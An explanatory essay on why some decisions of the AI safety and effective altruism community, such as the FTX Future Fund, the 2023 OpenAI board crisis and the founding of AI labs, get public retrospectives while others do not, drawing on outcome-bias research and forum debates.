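# Which decisions of the AI safety community are re-examined and which are not

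## The community, its decisions, and what a retrospective is

The AI safety community is the researchers, funders, advocates and organisations that work to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. It has no formal membership or governing body. Many members came to it through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, or through the rationalist movement, a mostly online circle of writers and readers who took an early interest in superhuman AI. Since about 2000, members have founded institutes and companies, given away hundreds of millions of dollars, joined boards and lobbied governments. People have argued publicly about some of these decisions for years but have barely discussed others.

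*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) distinguishes a broad sense of safety, preventing any harm from AI systems, from a "catastrophic conception" that limits the field to disasters from future systems. The AI safety community consists of people who work on safety in the narrow sense. Someone who studies biased hiring software works on safety in the broad sense but is mostly outside the community.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks that share a jargon, rely heavily on trust and reputation, and have a large influence on policy for their size. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper by critics of the movement, adds that the movement's funders overlap and that it developed mainly outside universities. This bears on which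 decisions are re-examined, because the people best placed to examine a decision often know whoever made it or have the same funders.

EA and AI safety overlap but are not the same. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but global health and development has received much more of the movement's money for years. EA also has no leader or spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, thinks this is healthy, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told."

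### What the community decides

Funding decisions are the easiest to trace. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. The OpenAI grant came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the funder. People in the community also start organisations, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington founded in 2019. They choose research directions, and around 2014 much of the effort moved from forecasting when advanced AI would arrive towards technical work on making it safe. They lobby, as the Future of Life Institute did with its 2023 open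 letter for a pause in AI development. They also decide against doing things, as MIRI did in late 2018 when it announced that it would by default no longer publish its research.

The timeline is meant to include the launch of every AI safety organisation and most of Open Philanthropy's grants, with a note that some small ones may be missing. Projects that nobody started have no date, so they don't appear in it and are easier to forget.

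Three episodes come up again and again when people argue about the community's past.

The earliest of these decisions was to found the AI labs. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it hoped to become a leading institution that could put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the statement the same day for the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, launched a rival, Anthropic. Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and announced $124 million in funding. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) lists Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the investors. Their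 fortunes also pay for much of the community's philanthropy. Both companies set out to reduce the dangers of AI, and both are now among the leading companies in the industry.

The Future Fund was the grantmaking arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. At its launch in February 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and its areas of interest included the safe development of AI. FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned, and Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported their distress over grants they had already committed. Bankman-Fried had also invested in AI labs, including Anthropic, which named him as the lead investor in its second funding round.

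On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had the job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him had left the board.

### Being examined and being judged

A retrospective is a public examination of a past decision, by insiders or outsiders. It can be a funder's review of its own grants, a long forum post, a journalist's book or an official inquiry. It must address whether the decision was sound or what else was possible, so a passing mention does not qualify. A private post-mortem does not qualify either, because outsiders cannot learn from it or dispute it.

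A retrospective can be written before anything has gone wrong. In June 2022, four months after its launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) published a review of its first 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million in total. Of these, 76, worth $20 million, concerned AI. The staff compared each programme with what they had expected of it. Regranting, which gave more than 100 outsiders budgets to give away, had turned up more new projects than they had hoped, while an open call for applications had attracted fewer new founders than expected. The review assessed programmes and mentioned individual grants only as examples. It named few of the 119 grants under $50,000, which together made up $2 million. The staff promised a more systematic look at the quality of the grants after October. By mid-November they had resigned, and the quality of the grants was no longer the pressing topic. One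 commenter on *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, was already asking about an allegation that people in EA had covered up earlier misconduct by Bankman-Fried.

Whether people examine a decision and how they then judge it are separate questions, but people confuse them because the outcome affects both. The effect on judgement is called outcome bias, which means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decider knew at the time.

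The classic demonstration is Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In the first of its five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

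The students knew the odds, so they could learn nothing from the result about how good the decision had been. They still rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, decisions that succeeded were rated 0.70 points higher than those that failed. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

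Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions of a case, so many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, dealt with both problems. They registered their plan in advance, recruited online, kept 692 participants and showed each a single version of the heart case. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the choice, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations.

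The replication has two limitations. No group read the case without an outcome, so it is unclear from the data whether success makes a decision look better or failure makes it look worse. Also, unlike the students in the 1988 study, most participants thought outcomes *should* count, so they were applying a standard they openly held. Only 44 people said outcomes should not count, and they still showed a sizeable bias (0.64 standard deviations).

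Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who knows less than the decider did can fairly treat a bad result as evidence of a bad decision. Outsiders judging a foundation or a board are nearly always in that position because, unlike the students in the experiments, they aren't told the probabilities. Some of what looks like outcome bias in arguments about FTX or the OpenAI board may therefore be a reasonable guess about facts the critics could not see.

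In the same passage, Baron and Hershey remark that "we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry" into policies that turn out well. They offer this as an example of sensible inference, but it also describes selective review, in which some kinds of decision are much more likely than others to get a retrospective. This selection happens before any judging starts. It can be measured as a review rate, the share of decisions of a given kind that anyone publicly examines. Even perfectly fair judges would form a lopsided picture if they saw only the failures. A community could also review everything it had done and judge all of it unfairly.

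### Action, omission and outcome

Decisions differ in how they turned out and in whether anyone acted. An omission is an available option that nobody took, by choice or by neglect. Combining the two distinctions gives four categories.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Action** | Open Philanthropy pays for the launch of CSET (2019) | The community builds projects on Bankman-Fried's money (2022) |
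| **Omission** | The Future Fund turns down grants that look harmful (2022) | The Future Fund turns down worthwhile grants out of caution (2022) |

Most of the discussion falls in the top right cell. The FTX money belongs there, and so does the failed attempt to remove Altman, for those who wanted him gone. The labs are harder to place because people still disagree about whether founding them turned out well, which also keeps them under discussion.

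Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET is a reasonable candidate for a quiet success, a decision that worked but produced no event that people would notice. The grant was $55 million over five years, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. CSET is still operating, and far fewer people argue about its grant than about OpenAI's.

Three of the four examples come from one year and involve one man's money. One of them is well known. The other two rest on a couple of sentences in the June 2022 review, where the FTX Future Fund staff wrote that their screening had stopped some grants that looked harmful, and that it might also have stopped good ones whose risks they could not assess. Both are suspicions, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have done. The same fund received over 1,700 applications to its open call and funded 69. When a reader asked under the launch post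 whether applications would become public, the staff said no, so outsiders have no list in which to look for the best idea among the 1,600 or so that were not funded.

Lack of information may explain more of this than lack of interest. In their third experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 40 people to rate a series of gambles, such as a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300, and told them what the rejected option would have paid. Participants rated the choice about 5 points higher, on a scale from −30 to 30, when the rejected option would have paid less rather than more. So people do judge a decision by what the alternative would have produced, if they are told. Baron and Hershey point out that this is usually unknown in medicine, and it is usually unknown in grantmaking too.

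A crisis can prompt a retrospective at once, because it forces everyone involved to explain how they got there. Without a crisis, a decision may still attract reviewers for years if it left a lasting, named result, as the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic did. Other decisions need, roughly in this order, a record that somebody acted, an outcome visible to people who were not involved, and somebody who wants to do the review. That could be a reporter, a critic, a donor or one of the people who made the decision, since reviewing decisions is nobody's job in this community. Even for famous decisions, the records are less complete than they look. In the OpenAI founding statement that Conn reprinted in 2015, AI should be spread as evenly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website reads "as possible".

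## Crises that start a retrospective, from FTX to the OpenAI board

A crisis makes a past decision easy to review because reviewers have a date to work back from and know who was in charge. Somebody has lost money or a job and wants an explanation, and reporters are already asking questions. If the dispute reaches court, or an organisation hires a law firm to investigate, lawyers collect emails and testimony that nobody else would have had the power or money to obtain. A small grant that came to nothing offers none of this. It is hard to say when it failed, and the recipient, who usually knows most about it, has little reason to publicise the failure.

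There is good experimental evidence for one part of this, that bad news attracts readers. *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed 22,743 tests in which the website Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story. The tests covered about 105,000 versions of stories, 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, while positive words lowered it.

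The 2.3 per cent is a relative increase. About 1.5 in every 100 views led to a click, so one additional negative word brought in roughly 35 extra clicks per 100,000 views. Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, so the wording must have caused the difference. But the tests compared headlines for the same story, so they don't show that readers prefer stories about failures to stories about successes. The experiment is evidence that negative wording slightly but consistently increases clicks. This effect cannot account for how much people wrote about FTX, which the size of the losses is enough to explain.

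### FTX and the investigation nobody ran

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and on 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy. It had passed customers' deposits to Alameda, and about $8 billion was missing. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

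Apart from the Future Fund, the organisation most exposed was Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States. EV was the legal home of about a dozen projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the careers advice service 80,000 Hours, and two AI organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and BlueDot Impact. It had taken FTX money, and its trustees included Nick Beckstead, the FTX Foundation's chief executive, and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism who was an adviser to the foundation.

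Soon after the bankruptcy, Effective Ventures (EV) hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Halperin (2023), who led the inquiry, had spent 11 years in the prosecutors' office that later tried Bankman-Fried. The team interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of documents. In December 2023, *EV updates* reported that Mintz had found no evidence that any EV employee, project leader or trustee knew of the fraud. Halperin noted that testimony at the trial was consistent with this finding, since three executives who had pleaded guilty said that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

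Robinson (2024), who ran EV's American arm from January 2023 and now heads CEA, gives several reasons for the inquiry in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. EV's leaders feared legal action by the FTX estate, the administrators recovering money for creditors, and wanted to know the facts beforehand. They also wanted to show the Charity Commission, the British regulator, that they were acting promptly, and to find out whether anyone at EV had done something for which they should lose influence. That last aim could have taken the inquiry well beyond the fraud, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because EV published the finding and almost nothing else. Robinson explained that more detail could expose people who had spoken in confidence and could waive legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers secret.

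The Mintz inquiry therefore does not meet the first section's definition of a retrospective. It answered a fairly narrow question in private, and the legal fees for it and related work came to more than $750,000.

Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' (EV's) American arm in 2023 without publicly explaining why. She gave her reasons within days of Sam Bankman-Fried's sentencing, in Kagan (2024), *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*. She wrote that she had left over serious disagreements with the board and with EA's leaders, particularly about their conduct before and after the FTX crisis. She said that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and shown no interest in reform or investigation afterwards. She called for an investigation "done externally and shared publicly" into the community's mistakes.

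In *Why hasn’t EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (2024), Rob Bensinger, a long-time MIRI employee, asked whether anybody in the world was being paid to find out what EA had got wrong. CEA staff told him that nobody was. Bensinger first described the Mintz inquiry as purely a check on legal risk. He later corrected this, saying that it had probably been somewhat broader and had perhaps covered conflict-of-interest policies, though nobody outside could be sure. He also withdrew a claim that Julia Wise of CEA had called for a full investigation. In November 2023, Wise and two co-authors had listed one among the projects they would like to see but had no capacity to carry out.

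#### The reasons people gave

Someone involved in EA's early response to the collapse gave Bensinger an explanation, which he posted under Kagan's update without naming the person. The source said that fair investigations of sensitive matters are hard, especially across many organisations, and that law firms are badly suited to the kind that would have helped. Lawyers were telling everyone to keep quiet, some relevant meetings had been held under confidentiality rules, and a court might demand an investigator's notes. Everyone was also exhausted, and many leaders thought they already knew what had happened and found it rather dull. The source thought that protecting reputations had little to do with it. This is one anonymous account, and the source admitted that it was about a year out of date, but much of it agrees with what Robinson later wrote under his own name.

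A commenter on Bensinger's post guessed that the job would take perhaps 100 interviews and one person-year of work, and that no one had done it because no one thought it was their responsibility. If the estimate is roughly right, money wasn't the obstacle, since EV had already spent more on lawyers than the work would have cost.

The legal risk that led to the Mintz inquiry also kept witnesses quiet. In late 2022 EV required its staff and board to get central approval for any public statement about FTX. In February 2023 it narrowed the rule to statements about EV's legal structure and its relationship with FTX. Robinson explained that EV's projects shared one legal body, so one person speaking openly could have harmed all of them. EV's American and British arms then settled with the FTX estate. The settlements ended a financial threat, but they also ended the proceedings in which a court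 might have made the documents public.

In October 2024 Robinson explained why he did not intend to commission any further investigation. An investigation could aim to restore trust by establishing who knew what and when, or to improve practice, like the blameless reviews that airlines hold after accidents. He doubted that either would succeed. Reporters, authors and prosecutors had already examined the events, so he thought anything new would have to come from people with legal or reputational reasons to stay silent. They would insist on anonymity, and findings based on anonymous sources would not restore trust. Sceptics would not believe an investigator from inside EA, and an outsider would struggle to understand the community.

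This is a serious argument against trying to write the definitive history, but a weaker one against smaller requests. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024), posted that July, listed dozens of factual questions, many of which a few people could have answered in an afternoon. It started from how much basic information outsiders still had to piece together. Bankman-Fried had been one of the four largest donors to 80,000 Hours before he founded Alameda, and had supplied at least a tenth of the nonprofit's income in its first six years. He had worked briefly for CEA and sat on its board. MacAskill had mentioned the board seat only in a footnote, 17 months after the collapse.

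The post also collected press reports that leaders had not addressed. *Time* reported that Alameda staff warned MacAskill and others in 2018 about Bankman-Fried's honesty and his relationships with subordinates. *The New Yorker* reported that in July 2022, four months before the collapse, someone told a private Slack group of EA leaders that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. Two years later, no leader had publicly acknowledged the Slack warning, except to say that they did not recall seeing it. According to the post, it was extremely unlikely that any leader knew of the fraud or should have foreseen it, but nobody could say who had received which warning or what they had done about it.

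One commenter under Kagan's update argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, so finding out who had heard which rumour would not help anyone catch the next one, and it would be better to borrow controls that listed companies already use. Another commenter thought "rumour" was misleading, because people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had reported specific dishonesty they had seen themselves. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the weakness of rumours was a reason to investigate, because leaders were still relying on them and a detailed case study might convince them to stop. When the first commenter asked why one should not work on better safeguards directly, Habryka said he would be pleased with either and saw little effort going into them. The two largely agreed about rumours but disagreed about whether people change their habits before somebody shows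 them in detail how the old ones failed.

Some opponents objected to holding an investigation at all. One reply to *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* called the idea scapegoating, an attempt to direct general disappointment at someone. Another predicted that people with useful information would stay away because they had "exposure" of their own.

EV did reform itself. All its trustees changed, it began background checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000, and it decided to spin off its projects and close. Robinson doubted that the new checks would have uncovered the fraud; he thought that would have taken a financial audit. The Charity Commission's own inquiry found no major problems, though it described some of EV's processes as suboptimal. Nobody appears to have carried out the investigation Kagan asked for. Four years after the collapse, despite forum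 posts, podcasts, a bestselling book and a criminal trial, anyone who wants to know how the community's leaders responded to the warnings must still compare newspaper reports with partial recollections.

### The part of FTX that people did not argue about

Scrutiny of the FTX collapse was also selective. A court examined the fraud, and reporters and forum users argued about the warnings. EV's finances got some attention because the collapse exposed them. Robinson called it embarrassing that some projects had spent money in 2022 that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. Hardly anyone asked whether the Future Fund had chosen good grants.

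The FTX Future Fund's staff had planned to review its grants, but they resigned during the crisis before they could. Nobody else had planned such a review, although the crisis set off years of argument about FTX.

On 23 November 2026, Young (2026) posted *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* on LessWrong. He wrote that the field seemed to be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting much like 2022", when the Future Fund let outsiders give away its money. He asked what mistakes grantmakers had made and which grants had done the most harm, and said he was not interested in the fraud.

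In its first hours the thread had five comments, all by Young and Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, a platform that also uses regrantors. Chen thought that "the major errors were errors of omission not commission". He also questioned the Future Fund's decision to keep its regrantors' names private, which was meant to stop people from courting them. He respected that aim but suspected the secrecy had not really worked, and Manifund names its regrantors. Young had heard of groups of friends performing for regrantors, and of one regrantor who had funded people they found attractive.

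These are second-hand stories from two people, and they can't establish how good or bad the grants were. But they do raise practical questions for anyone who gives away money through regrantors, such as whether to publish the regrantors' names and how to handle conflicts of interest. People can answer these questions without the evidence in a criminal case. However, a poor grant has no victims who can sue, and the people who know most about it were often its recipients, who may also have had a reason to keep quiet while the FTX estate was trying to recover donations.

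Even in this thread, discussion drifted back to the donor. Young commented that it was "obvious in hindsight" that Coefficient Giving should have paid for investigations of both Bankman-Fried and its own backers, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He added that he would welcome applications from investigative journalists to Lightcone Commons, a funding programme. The proposal is reasonable, but it plainly looks obvious because of the outcome, and it concerns the part of the story that everyone was already discussing.

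### The OpenAI board

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 invited re-examination, especially because the board explained almost nothing. It said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no example. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Reporters needed an explanation, and they could document the directors' links to effective altruism.

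Within days of the OpenAI board firing Sam Altman in November 2023, press coverage had linked the decision to effective altruism (EA). Semafor, a news site, reported that people with "deep ties" to EA held three of the six board seats. It named Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and said that a fourth director, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, held sympathetic views. The article described the movement as strangely detached from practical expertise. In *The Information*, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". The collapse of FTX helped the story spread, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been convicted only weeks earlier. Bloomberg, *The Wall Street Journal*, *Wired* and Semafor all mentioned him or his company in articles about EA and OpenAI.

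The next day, the journalist Garrison Lovely checked the claims in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, published in his newsletter, Obsolete. Toner and McCauley did have deep ties to effective altruism, and Lovely criticised OpenAI for earlier denying that any director was an effective altruist. The evidence that D'Angelo was one was thin. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, and Semafor said, without linking to an example, that he had echoed EA's worries about AI. None of the long-standing EA members Lovely asked considered D'Angelo one of them. The EA Forum had 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Lovely also pointed out that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had worried about superintelligent machines, as Sutskever did.

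Counting forum mentions is a crude method, but anyone can repeat it. The vote count also supports Lovely, because two directors on a board of six could not have removed Altman alone. D'Angelo and Sutskever had both co-founded companies worth billions, so inexperience does not explain their votes. Lovely also noticed that Semafor had reminded readers of Bankman-Fried's role in EA without disclosing that he had once been Semafor's largest outside investor, contributing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before launch.

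Since then, most of the evidence has come through lawyers. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the company published a summary that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI, like EV, announced the findings itself and kept the full report private. Toner gave her own account on a podcast that May, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

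The most detailed evidence came from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. When Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, he testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He said much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He also described talks that weekend about a merger with Anthropic.

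None of this proves that the directors' EA links were irrelevant, because a complaint about lying can matter to people worried about AI risk. It does make the original explanation look incomplete. The evidence came out because Musk had the money and the legal standing to demand testimony, and nobody had either in the case of FTX and the EA leadership.

### What the public noticed

Press coverage had now tied effective altruism to two scandals. Surveys suggest that most of the public never noticed, although people in the community expected lasting damage to its name. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), a compilation posted by Ben West of CEA, concluded that the collapse had not changed sentiment towards EA very much. Among 233 university students who had heard of EA, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first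 heard it. About 99 per cent of American adults who knew of EA did not mention FTX.

One reader objected that people whose opinion of EA had fallen would not necessarily say so when asked what the term meant, and suggested asking about concerns directly. Another asked about the groups EA recruits from, such as machine-learning researchers and Bay Area technology workers, but West knew of no plans to survey them. AI safety organisations hire from these groups, so their opinion matters more to the field than that of the average American.

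People also disagreed about how to read the community's own survey. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* describes a December 2022 survey of EA members, which the research group ran with CEA. Satisfaction with the community had fallen by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5, and over 30 per cent said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leadership. The summary called the fall in satisfaction significant but small. A commenter on West's compilation replied that members rarely give scores below 7, so a one-point drop covers much of the range they use. Another reader reported that, of the 951 people with scores from before and after, 43 per cent had gone down and 4 per cent up. That is a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is hard to call small.

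In October 2023 another commenter on the compilation reported a clear decline in donations, web traffic and sign-ups, including a fall of about 70 per cent in new pledges to Giving What We Can. Some of the decline may reflect the loss of FTX's money for outreach rather than a loss of faith.

Later surveys used better questions. Elsey and Moss (2025) surveyed about 5,600 American adults for *Wave 2 of Pulse* between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. Only about 1 per cent could explain effective altruism in their own words. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023), an earlier check on a high YouGov figure, had reached much the same estimate.

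Of the respondents who knew of EA, 65 to 70 per cent viewed it positively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated EA 4.4 on average, against 5.6 for those who had not. This gap is a correlation, and it rests on the few dozen respondents who passed the strictest test of awareness. Elsey cautioned in a reply that some people may know of EA only because of FTX, so the gap does not show how an existing supporter would react to the news. Memory of the scandal is also fading, with 16 per cent of respondents recognising FTX, three points fewer than the year before, while 62 per cent recognised OpenAI.

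The FTX crisis barely registered with the public but hit the community hard, which is consistent with the demand for a retrospective coming from within the community. In Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey of EA members, published in March 2024, 46 per cent wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it already had, and 26 per cent did not.

### Opposite lessons

What should change is less clear. In "Against Learning From Dramatic Events" (2024), Scott Alexander, a blogger and effective altruist, argued that the community had drawn opposite lessons from the FTX and OpenAI crises.

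| What people said after FTX | What people said after the OpenAI firing |
|---|---|
| Call out a deceptive chief executive early, even without firm proof | Never accuse a chief executive of deception without firm proof |
| Companies need strong boards | Strong boards are dangerous and should tread carefully |
| In a scandal, stay quiet until a lawyer approves | In a scandal, give your side at once |
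| Do the plainly right thing and avoid clever strategy | Play corporate politics well or lose |

Alexander accepted that EA had made mistakes both times, but argued that people acquire good judgement by seeing how things turn out in many situations. He thought that anyone who changes course sharply after one disaster will overcorrect, fail in the opposite way, and then swing back. He therefore recommended changing one's mind only a little after any single event, even a very large one.

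The advice to update only a little after a scandal suits people who had already taken the risk seriously. Suppose a grantmaker thinks the chance of a major donor scandal in any decade is either 10 or 30 per cent, and considers the two equally likely. The overall estimate is 20 per cent. After one scandal, the higher figure becomes three times as likely as the lower, and the estimate rises only to 25 per cent. If the grantmaker had instead been 90 per cent sure that the chance was 1 per cent, and had put the remaining 10 per cent on its being 30, one scandal would raise the estimate from about 4 per cent to 23. Not everyone at EV had taken the risk seriously, and projects there were spending money that FTX had promised but not yet paid.

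One reader on the EA Forum liked most of the essay but objected that the list of lessons caricatured what EA's critics had said. The pairs are also less contradictory than they look, since a board can raise concerns early and still have its evidence ready before it acts. Lovely had already noticed that the cases were nearly mirror images. Early Alameda staff failed to remove Bankman-Fried because they lacked the power, while OpenAI's directors had the formal power and lost anyway. A reader could conclude from both that formal authority achieves little without people who will back it.

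Alexander's warning is about how far to revise one's beliefs after a crisis, and a community could follow it and still want to know who ignored which warning. In April 2024, Bensinger wrote an imaginary dialogue with an opponent of an investigation. The opponent argues that whatever biases misled EA about Bankman-Fried must have misled it in many other cases, and that the only reason to give this one a thousand times more attention is that it was in the news. Bensinger replies that extreme cases can reveal faults that stay hidden when little is at stake, and that people will put more time into a question when everyone is considering it at once. He called the argument "somewhat compelling" but still wanted the investigation.

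## Why the founding of AI labs is judged again and again

People keep writing retrospectives on OpenAI and Anthropic, even between crises, because both companies stay in the news. They release products, raise money, lose senior staff and end up in court. Each event gives somebody a reason to ask whether people who worry about AI should have helped to build the company. A grant programme that spreads the same money over a hundred researchers rarely gives anyone a reason to re-examine it, because its results end up in the researchers' papers and careers, and few readers could trace them back to the programme.

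An organisation that is often in the news could have its founding re-examined far more often than one that rarely is, even if the two foundings were equally wise. For illustration, suppose that each newsworthy event has a 5 per cent chance of prompting somebody to re-examine the organisation's founding. An organisation that makes the news twice, when it opens and when it closes, has about a 10 per cent chance of ever being re-examined in this way. One that makes the news 50 times has a 92 per cent chance and can expect two or three reviews. The real gap is probably wider, because people care more about how a company began once it is rich and powerful.

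### DeepMind, OpenAI and the 2017 grant

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg met one of their first backers, the investor Peter Thiel, through a conference run by the organisation now called MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Thiel and Tallinn were also the key funders of the early AI safety field. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

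That purchase helped bring about OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly build advanced AI anyway, so it would be good if somebody other than Google built it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit. Musk had started warning about AI the year before, when he also recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that shaped much of the community's thinking.

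In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The compliment was barbed, since Yudkowsky has spent most of his career warning against building such systems. People argue about DeepMind's origins less often than about OpenAI's, perhaps because most news about DeepMind has also been news about Google for more than a decade.

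The community's largest direct contribution to OpenAI came in March 2017. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million, or $10 million a year for three years, and explained its reasons at length because the grant was so large and unusual. Its staff expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work, and he was to visit about once a week.

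The argument for the grant depended on the staff's forecast that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. The staff admitted that they had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but believed that its leaders had since moved closer to their view. They also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

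Open Philanthropy also said in advance how it would judge its grant to OpenAI, with informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. The reviewers would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and whether the two still agreed about the main risks. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the deeper review, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Outsiders have judged the grant many times since, mostly by other standards.

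One early criticism of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI did not depend on how the grant turned out. Within weeks of the announcement, Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else for the board seat. Hoffman thought this was an endorsement, because Open Philanthropy was vouching for OpenAI as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. That October, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI an eighth as much, also over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

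Later verdicts on the 2017 grant followed the news about OpenAI. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and one effective altruist concluded that the grant had been worthwhile. Another still thought it a good bet on the evening of 18 November 2023, the day after the board fired Altman. Altman returned within days, and in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to use the promised computing power. Neither verdict lasted long, and neither was based on new information about 2017.

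New evidence came from a commenter in the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who reported rereading messages from 2016 and discussing the matter with Karnofsky. The commenter put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have had to raise money before 2019 and create its for-profit arm sooner, or that its first donors would have given more. In this account, Altman was inviting Open Philanthropy to take part more than he was bargaining for money. The commenter also warned that a single director's influence is hard to establish.

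Another participant doubted that the money made no difference, and compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. An extra $30 million would give a 26 per cent chance of success to a lab that could otherwise afford no draws, but would add only about 3.5 percentage points for a lab that could already afford 200. The participant accepted that the gain would be small if OpenAI had access to much more money.

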